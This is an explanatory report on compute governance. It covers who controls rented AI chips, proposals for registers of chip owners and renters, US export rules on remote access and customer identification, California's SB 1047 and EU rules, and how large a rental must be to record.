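# Tracking rented AI compute: temporary cloud access, renter identity and the control of frontier training runs

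## Who controls an AI chip when it is rented out

Developers of advanced AI models train them in data centres that house tens of thousands of specialised chips. A few developers belong to companies that own such chips, while others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of the chips they use from cloud companies. The owner of a chip therefore often doesn't decide what it computes, and anyone who wants to know which organisations can train a powerful model has to identify those that rent chips as well as those that own them.

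Researchers in compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through computing hardware, have proposed registers of AI chips, their owners and their renters, kept by a public or independent body. *OHGOOD* (Jones, 2024), a proposal for such a body, gives the usual reason for starting with hardware, which is that advanced chips are harder to obtain than data or algorithms. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public collection of 250 billion web pages, and researchers have published many of the key advances in algorithms, but the best chips cost $40,000 or more apiece and only a few companies can make them.

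### Operations, chip-hours and the H100

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic involved in training and using AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

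Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022, serves as the common yardstick. Its peak speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the methods paper of a research group that estimates who uses the world's AI chips. On 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, the peak is half that, about 9.9 × 10^14. No real job runs at peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a fair figure for a large training run. One H100 working for one hour, or 3,600 seconds, then performs

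9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations.

A chip-hour is one accelerator rented for one hour. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour. This estimate falls to 1.1 × 10^18 at 30% utilisation and could double for a developer who trains entirely in 8-bit numbers.

A training run of 10^25 operations needs about 7 million chip-hours. That would take a little under 19 days on 16,000 H100s, the number Meta used for its Llama 3 405B model in 2024, and almost ten months on 1,000. Estimating the size of a run therefore requires knowing both the number of chips and how long they are used. At $1.30 an hour, a typical price for a three-year H100 rental in August 2025, the 7 million chip-hours would cost about $9 million.

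US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same result. TPP doesn't account for how long a chip is used, so a thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million whether a customer rents them for an afternoon or a year.

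### From one hour to several years

In on-demand rental, the loosest arrangement, a customer opens an account with a provider (a company that rents out access to accelerators, whether or not it owns them), starts some machines, pays by the hour and stops when the work is finished. A reserved block fixes the quantity and dates in advance, say 512 chips for two weeks, which suits a job that must keep its chips until it finishes. The largest developers mostly sign contracts that last years. OpenAI reportedly does this, so the same chips stay in its fleet as it adds more.

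Companies can rent large amounts of compute on short terms. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, and told investors that the compute cost significantly more than comparable multi-year supply. The figure comes from the company's amended share prospectus, which *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) analysed for investors.

A chip rental can end before the date set in its contract. Under agreements made in May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its Colossus data centres through May 2029, but either company may end them on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced in Willison (2026). Cape Fear Advisors adds that this right begins only after initial periods, the first of which ends in January 2027. A record of such a rental needs an end date that the parties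 can revise.

Some companies rent accelerators and then rent them out to others. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, earned 45% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from a single customer, which Epoch AI says is almost certainly Microsoft. Because Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds, knowing that it rents the chips isn't enough to tell whether its own staff or one of its customers uses them. A chain of resellers can hide the end user completely.

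### Owners, providers, renters and end users

US export officials encountered this division of control when they wrote a January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, which the government has since withdrawn. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its guidance on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that one party may own a data centre while others guard it, own the chips, run the digital security and use the compute.

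Anthropic's newest arrangements also split the ownership, operation and use of compute among several companies. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the compute, as Forlini (2026) reported from the first version of the prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. One company, Fluidstack, develops and operates data centres for Anthropic, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. A financing vehicle owns some of the other chips Anthropic uses. It bought them from Google, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A regulator who looked up the owner of those chips would find this vehicle, which exists to hold them,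 rather than Anthropic.

The table sets out what each party can normally see and do. One company may fill several of the roles.

| Role | What it can see | What it can start or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Electricity use, deliveries, people on site | Can cut the power; cannot start a job |
| Chip owner | Serial numbers, lease payments | Can reclaim the chips if the lease allows; cannot start a job unless it also runs them |
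| Provider | Customer account, bills, how hard the hardware works; normally not code or data | Can grant, suspend or end access |
| Reseller | Its own customer's account and bills; often less about the hardware than the provider | Can cut off its own customer |
| Renter | Its own bills and the chips under its contract | Can start and stop jobs, and can let others use the chips |
| End user | The model, the code, the data and the purpose | Starts, changes and stops the training run |

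Apart from whoever is training the model, the cloud provider has the best view of how a rented chip is used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that every provider holds billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used. They judge this likely to be enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to measure how much compute a customer consumes. To see what data went into a model or which safety tests the developer ran, the provider would need the customer's code and data. The provider can also refuse or withdraw service, so regulators can work through it to cut off access to compute as well as to obtain records.

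Paying for computing capacity does not always mean controlling the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models on their own clouds for their own customers, and Anthropic pays for that capacity. Epoch AI counts it as roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025, but notes that a developer may lack operational control of such chips and be unable to move them to research. For a register meant to find training runs, these chips differ from a cluster on which Anthropic can start any job it likes.

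A chip's location doesn't establish who controls it. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Two competing developers can therefore share a complex that one of them owns, and only a record of which chips, or at least how many, each controls can show how the compute is divided between them.

### Who rents from whom in 2026

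Many developers rent chips because building data centres takes a lot of money up front, and large operators can build them more cheaply than small ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading American developers. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which count each chip in proportion to its peak 8-bit speed. For example, a Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 because it is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

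| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (90% interval) | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rents, principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rents; in 2025 mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Parent company, Meta, which has also signed rentals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius |
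| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Parent company, SpaceX |

The cloud partners of OpenAI and Anthropic own "virtually all" of the capacity the two companies use. The list of partners has grown quickly. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised Microsoft a minimum of $44.9 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Google $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). A series of deals with SpaceX gives Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029.

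Smaller and newer providers have joined them. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, described a six-year, $45 billion rental of 460 megawatts from Nscale. The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group* covers a six-year contract with a company that began in social media. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that OpenAI has rented 457 megawatts of AMD chips from TensorWave for six years. That is nearly a quarter of the 1.9 gigawatts that all of OpenAI ran on at the end of 2025. A reporting rule that covered only the three or four biggest clouds would miss the TensorWave contract.

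These sums are contractual commitments and don't measure how many chips are in use. Anthropic owes the three cloud providers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Of its roughly $895.4 billion in total commitments, about $213.8 billion either depends on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing or a building, or is subject to termination rights. A register built from signed contracts would include hardware that Anthropic may never receive, so rental records have to be based on deliveries.

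### What a list of owners leaves out

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. A register of owners would list most of the world's chips under those five companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear in it. Yet those two companies and xAI, now part of SpaceX, together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

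A register of chip owners would list nearly all of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents under other companies. By the conversion above, all of these chips training at 40% utilisation would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations in a day, enough for four training runs of 10^25 operations each. They never all train at once, since many of them serve customers.

The same register would overstate how much compute the owners' own laboratories control. About half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's working fleet at 46%, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%. When a company supplies compute to its own laboratory, no contract separates provider from customer. Heim and colleagues therefore argue that rules on providers should also cover internal supply, so that a developer cannot avoid them by claiming it is not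 a customer.

Journalists and analysts have uncovered the biggest rental deals, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft, without a register, but their information is patchy. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings to the US securities regulator and found eighteen relationships of supply, investment or hosting. Both sides named each other in only four. Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. These companies have a legal duty to inform investors. A private start-up that rents a few thousand chips for two months may leave no public trace.

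### OHGOOD and the temporary transfer

In May 2024, Adam Jones published a proposal for OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, an international non-profit that would keep a register of chip owners. Jones was filling a gap in Shavit's earlier scheme for verifying training runs, which had assumed that such a directory existed. Without one, nobody could be confident that a developer had declared all of its training.

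Under Jones's plan, manufacturers would register each new chip under an identifier that is hard to remove or forge. Buyers would have to confirm each sale, so that sellers could not falsely claim to have sold chips. They would also have to pass an identity check and declare their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control them. Owners would report chips that they destroyed or lost. The register would be public by default. Pressure to comply could come from a treaty, national regulators, cutting offenders off from new chips, or a refundable deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, which the current owner would get back in instalments over five years. Later, the body might drop ageing chips from the register or start collecting data on how heavily owners use their chips.

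Jones proposes a separate process for rentals, arguing that whoever rents the chips may be the party that ultimately controls them. The post's examples, OpenAI on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's and Amazon's, reflect the market in 2024. Those rentals continue, but both developers now also rent from several other companies, which strengthens the argument. Jones would treat a rental as a temporary transfer. A sale replaces the recorded owner, whereas a rental would keep the owner's entry and add a second one for the renter, with a start date and later an end date.

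Renting out a chip is only partly like selling it, because a provider can still suspend the renter's account, while a seller gives up all power over the chip. Control is therefore divided during a rental, and the register has to show both the provider and the renter. It also has to handle far more entries, since a chip that changes owners twice in its life may change renters twice in a day. For this reason, Jones wants the process to be simple, and suggests that renters could authorise providers to file the records for them and that records of lower-risk rentals could be less detailed. The post covers renting in five short paragraphs and does not specify which rentals count, how anyone would establish the renter's identity or who would check the entries.

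## What the law already asks cloud providers to find out

As of December 2026, US export law requires some companies to find out who rents their AI chips. The requirement covers renters that may belong to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and it applies to whoever exports the chips, passes them on or changes their use. In 2024, US officials drafted a much broader rule that would have required cloud providers to check the identity of every foreign customer, but it appears never to have taken effect. California's legislature passed its own requirement that year, but the governor vetoed it.

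### Shipping a chip and renting it out

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, advised in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity. It took the same view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. An exporter could therefore need a licence to ship a chip to a customer, but a data centre needed none to let that customer use the same chip over the internet.

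This difference mattered more after 17 November 2023, when exporters began to need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms this requirement. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian provider.

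### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

A new regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, narrows this gap. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that contains it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A recent executive order made "super intelligence" the official American term for AI.

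The regulation controls rentals by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China. Under the published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials will decide on applications case by case.

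A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or about 760 H100s, according to another law firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with two linked sites must therefore count what both supply to the companies in question.

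Suppose a provider in Japan orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, so an exporter that knows of the plan needs a licence, even though the subsidiary is in Japan. If the provider plans to rent the subsidiary only 500 chips, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, and has no other such customers, the exporter needs no licence under § 744.24.

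Companies can't avoid the rule by declining to ask about their customers. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials may infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The bureau also expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and to find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a share of them, even through other companies. This inquiry covers more than the licence test, which depends on whether the customer has its headquarters or parent in a listed country. A minority shareholder in Shanghai wouldn't by itself bring a Singaporean company under that test, but the provider has to find out about the shareholder before it can judge whether the test is met.

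A server manufacturer cannot see the customer accounts of the data centre it supplies, so in practice it has to ask the operator, and the operator has to ask its renters. Because the rule covers indirect access, an operator that rents to a reseller also has to find out who the reseller's customers are. Each company relies on what the next one tells it, and the last company in the chain has the best information but may also have the strongest reason to hide it.

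### Chips already in the data centre

The licence requirement also covers changes of use after delivery. Otherwise, a provider could install its chips first and find Chinese customers later. If a data centre abroad begins to supply more than the limit to these companies, the change legally counts as a transfer of the chips, even though they stay in their racks. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must then obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this holds even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

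A provider that was already supplying such customers before 19 November has 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. A provider that fails to do so will "face future export restrictions", which suggests that the main penalty would be trouble buying more chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so providers may dispute how far officials can apply the rule retroactively.

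The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption needs to know what its renter is doing with the chips as well as who the renter is. A renter can use the same chips to rank videos one month and train a language model the next, and the provider normally sees neither the code nor the data.

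The bureau now also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. The requirement applies regardless of the end user, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files reports. Officials can use each licence application to ask who will rent the chips.

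These requirements are in an interim final rule, so they already bind companies, although the bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites, so either may change.

The rule creates no register of renters. A provider that serves no company from a listed country, or stays under the limit, needs no licence under § 744.24 and so files no application naming its customers. When a French start-up rents 5,000 chips from a French provider, the provider must make sure that the start-up has no Chinese parent, but it may keep the answer in its own files. Chips sold to a data centre in Texas never leave the country, so the licence requirement appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents them. The rule does give large providers outside the United States a legal reason to learn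 the headquarters and ultimate parent of every big renter, so they would already hold part of the information a rental record needs.

### Renters of H200s in China

Under an earlier rule, in force since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power to China and Macau case by case. It previously presumed that it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the upper limit at a TPP of 21,000 per chip and also caps memory speed. Officials still presume refusal for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

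The applicant, normally the exporter, must obtain from the recipient, and pass to the bureau, a description of the know-your-customer procedures that will prevent military, intelligence and weapons users and blacklisted companies from using the chips remotely. It must also supply a list of the intended remote end users who rent computing infrastructure and are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places.

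If the recipient is itself a cloud provider, the exporter must also verify that the provider will not transfer model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone the application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees. The exporter must also verify that the provider will not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions cover the trained model as well as the hardware, since a barred user who obtains the weights has no need to rent the chips that produced them.

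Of the measures in force, this comes closest to an official list of renters, but it has large gaps. It covers only the users intended at the time of application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, although a cloud company's customers change daily. It omits a renter from France or Brazil with no parent in the eight places. The information also passes from the renter to the Chinese provider, then to the American exporter and the government, and the exporter has little power to check what it receives. The bureau says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate.

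The bureau seems to have expected little investigation. It estimated that there would be 100 more applications a year, taking 28.3 more hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes each. An exporter might complete a form in that time, but could hardly establish who is behind a data centre's customers.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

Both rules are based on the export of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed on 29 January 2024, was based on customer accounts instead and would have covered chips in the United States.

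The US effort to identify foreign cloud customers grew out of concern about hacking. Foreign attackers were renting American servers briefly, using them to steal data or spy, and moving to new ones before investigators could act. Some rented through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties for foreign resellers and reporting on large AI training runs.

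The proposal applied to providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. It set no minimum rental size and included free trials, virtual private servers and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The same rule would have covered someone renting one small server for a blog and a company renting 10,000 GPUs.

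Each provider would have written a customer identification programme and collected at least the following from every customer:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account

If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25% of it. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

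Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, forming a "reasonable belief" about who each one was. They could have chosen their own methods, with or without documents. If a check failed, the provider would have followed its own programme in deciding whether to refuse the account, watch it more closely or close it. But providers would have had to sort foreigners from Americans using unverified details supplied by customers, so a foreign renter who passed as an American would have skipped the check. The department evidently saw this problem, because it asked the public whether those details would be enough to tell the two apart.

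American resellers counted as providers and would have had to run their own checks. Foreign resellers would have needed a programme of the same standard. An American provider would have had 30 days to drop a foreign reseller once it had evidence that the reseller had no such programme or did not apply it. Providers would also have had to certify their programmes every year and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

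A provider would also have had to tell the department when it knew, or had reason to know, of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would have given the customer's identifying details and stated that the run existed. The department planned to define such models later by technical conditions, which might include training compute. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, or about 70 million H100 chip-hours. Providers would have been responsible for reporting because they can see more of a run than anyone else outside the customer's organisation. Heim and colleagues found that providers can probably recognise large-scale training from billing and hardware data, which suggests that reporting was workable for the largest runs.

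### What companies objected to

The department had already asked for views in September 2021, before AI training entered the plan, and its 2024 proposal responds to the 21 comments it received. Some commenters predicted that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to evade them. The department did not rebut this directly, and its flexible standard of reasonable belief doesn't solve the problem. A determined attacker can steal or buy an identity, although this is harder for a rental worth millions of dollars than for a single server.

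Most commenters expected substantial costs. They reported that providers had no common practice for identifying customers and normally collected only an email address and a payment method. In response, the department let each provider fit its programme to its size and risks, and allowed American resellers to adopt the programme of the provider they bought from. It also proposed to exempt providers that followed good security practices against abuse, although some commenters objected that exemptions would defeat the purpose.

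Other commenters raised privacy law, especially the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The department replied that the law either did not protect the information in question or contained exemptions that applied. Commenters also argued that the 2021 order did not extend to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and the department responded by excluding those subsidiaries entirely. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary, for example, would have had no duties as a provider in its own right.

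The 2024 text met stronger opposition. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents companies that run internet infrastructure, had "grave concerns" about it and found "fatal flaws" in it. The group expected harm to a wide range of companies, to users who value the security of their personal and commercial data, and ultimately to American national security. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by ITIF, a think tank that favours technological innovation, accepted the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but judged the proposed measures too flawed to be effective.

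Much of this criticism is about the proposal's breadth. A rule covering every virtual server puts costs and privacy risks on millions of ordinary customers. A register of large AI rentals would cover far fewer customers, most of them companies that already sign negotiated contracts. The doubt about evasion applies to the register as well as the broader rule.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Order 14110, which had instructed the department to require the training-run reports and the duties on foreign resellers. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still require identity checks on foreign customers. It appears not to have done so, nor to have formally answered the 2024 objections, so American providers appear to have no general duty to verify who rents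 from them.

### California's computing-cluster duties

SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, would have covered domestic renters too. Its best-known provisions concerned developers, but a separate section applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster, defined as a set of machines with fast network links and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly the peak of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

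| | Federal proposal, 2024 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers concerned | All, with identity checks for foreigners only | American and foreign, if they use enough compute to train a covered model |
| Purpose of the rental | Not part of the minimum data | Business purpose, and whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
| Internet addresses | Those used to reach or manage the account | The same, with the date and time of each access |
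| Repeat customers | Same checks for each new beneficial owner | New assessment before each use of that size |
| Keeping of records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years, open to the state's Attorney General on request |
| Power to stop | Procedure for closing accounts that fail the check | Ability to shut down promptly everything the customer uses to train or run models |

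SB 1047 was much closer to what a register of training runs needs, because it singled out large users and would have required operators to find out about their plans. But its threshold was so high that a developer could have trained a model using 10^25 operations, the size in the earlier examples, without triggering any duty for the operator.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but puts no duties on cluster operators.

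### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered controlling rentals more directly. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the bureau its powers, so that the Commerce Department could control a foreign person's remote access to a chip in the same way as the chip's export. Officials would no longer need a shipment or transfer to require a licence, and could in principle regulate a Chinese company's use of a data centre in Texas.

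The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The House passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate, which does not appear to have approved it. If it becomes law, the Act would authorize the department to require providers to identify their customers, but no provider would have to do so under the Act until the department wrote a rule setting the thresholds, the questions and the countries.

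### Europe, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the model's developer, which it calls the "provider". A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used. A cloud company that only rents out the chips isn't a provider and has no duty to report the run. European regulators therefore rely on developers to come forward, and have no list of rentals to check the notifications against. European clouds do have to screen for Russian customers, because EU sanctions restrict the sale of high-performance computing and AI services to Russia.

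Britain has no comparable rule on the renters of AI chips. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require cloud companies to secure their own systems and report incidents. A bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would extend similar duties to data centres.

China has the broadest identification duty of the three. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires companies that sell cloud services or server hosting to obtain a customer's real identity when they sign the contract, and to refuse service to anyone who won't give it. The duty covers Chinese and foreign customers, however little compute they rent, so a Chinese provider should know the name of every customer who rents GPUs. But the law was written for fraud investigations, and it doesn't require the provider to find out whether the customer is training a model or how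 large the run is.

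## Deciding which rentals are large enough to record

A register that kept a full record of every rental would include a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Providers would file millions of entries about people who could never train a powerful model, and those people would lose some privacy for no benefit. Jones's proposal leaves open how large a rental has to be to need a full record. The threshold could be based on the number of chips a renter holds at once, the chip-hours used over some period, the training compute those chip-hours could provide, or the amount the renter pays.

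### Thresholds in chips and dollars

If an H100 performs 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, takes about 70 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days (2,160 hours), a developer would need about 32,500 chips. A run of 10^25 operations, the size that developers must report to the European Commission, would need a tenth as many chips in the same time.

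The limit of 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 US export rule corresponds to 758 H100s. They would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year.

Many developers now rent Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia rates one of them, the B200, at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.3 times the H100's speed. At 40% utilisation, a B200 performs about 3.2 × 10^18 operations per hour, and its TPP is 36,000. The costs below assume rental prices of $2.95 an hour for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200, the figures for 28 November 2026 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

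| | 12,000,000 TPP held for 90 days | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip-hours | 1.6 million | 7 million | 70 million |
| H100s needed for 90 days | 758 | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| Cost on H100s | $4.8 million | $21 million | $207 million |
| B200 chip-hours | 0.7 million | 3.1 million | 31 million |
| B200s needed for 90 days | 333 | 1,430 | 14,300 |
| Cost on B200s | $6.8 million | $29 million | $294 million |

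Meta reported that training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.8 million H100 chip-hours. This roughly matches the conversion, which predicts about 27 million chip-hours for that many operations. The error hardly matters when the candidate thresholds differ by factors of ten.

### Counting the chips a renter holds

The number of chips is the easiest of the four measures to collect. The provider and customer usually agree on it before the rental starts, so the register could have a record before any training begins.

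A pure chip count ignores time, however, so it can capture small jobs and miss large ones. A drug company that runs simulations on 1,000 H100s for one day uses 24,000 chip-hours, about a three-hundredth of what a 10^25 run needs, yet it would exceed a threshold of 758 chips. Biden's order asked for reports on clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster of 50,000 H100s would have been exempt because it has only about half that peak, although at 40% utilisation it performs 10^26 operations in 58 days.

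The network condition in that definition is worth keeping because it helps distinguish a large training run from many small rentals. Chips in a large run exchange data constantly, so developers want them on fast links, whereas a thousand customers renting one chip each don't need their machines to communicate. Providers can apply the condition because they know how they have wired their own clusters.

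A threshold in TPP adjusts for faster chips, but only roughly. TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest result, and Nvidia built the B300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's TPP is roughly 60,000, so 200 of them reach the US limit of 12,000,000, even though a B300 is only about as fast as a B200 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Nvidia's H20, which it designed to fit under earlier US export limits, has a TPP below 2,400 but fast memory. A renter could use 5,000 H20s without passing the limit, and they would be a powerful cluster for work that depends more on memory than on arithmetic, such as generating text with a large model.

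### Counting chip-hours

Providers already count chip-hours to bill their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that they add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them to operations and monitor the total, which would not require seeing the customer's code or data. The paper suggests warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing an identity check would lose access.

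This measure catches renters who use too few chips to be caught by a chip count but run them for a long time. However, it can leave the provider little time to investigate. Suppose the threshold is 7 million H100 chip-hours. A renter with 4,000 chips passes 80% of the threshold after 58 days and reaches the threshold 15 days later, which gives the provider time to investigate. A renter with 40,000 chips reaches the threshold only 35 hours after passing 80%.

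If a provider restarts its count of a customer's compute every quarter, the customer can use just under the limit in March and the same amount again in April. A rolling window, which totals the previous 90 days of use each day, prevents this, though a very slow run can still stay under the limit. One provider's total also leaves out whatever the customer rents elsewhere, so the register has to be able to add up rentals across providers.

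Chip-hours don't show whether a customer is training a model or serving it to users. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would use either very little compute or far more than the threshold. That was plausible in 2023 for a threshold set at the scale of GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train by the estimate they cite, but it is less plausible in 2026 for a threshold of a few million dollars. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip-rental market, describes a busy middle segment in which smaller laboratories and AI companies sign contracts for one to three years. It attributes much of the year's growth in demand to serving models, especially to software agents that work through tasks in many steps. A low threshold would therefore cover many companies that don't train large models.

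### Estimating training compute

Laws and proposals mostly define important models by training compute, so a register using the same measure would fit them best. But training compute is the hardest of the four measures to obtain. A provider that knows the chip-hours still has to assume a utilisation and a number format. For 7 million H100 chip-hours, 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic gives about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, while 40% in 8-bit arithmetic gives 2 × 10^25. The same rental could therefore fall on either side of the EU's threshold, depending on the assumptions.

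Some of the compute also goes to experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that development may take two to four times the compute of the training run, so a customer that used 10^25 operations in total may have used only a quarter of them to train its model.

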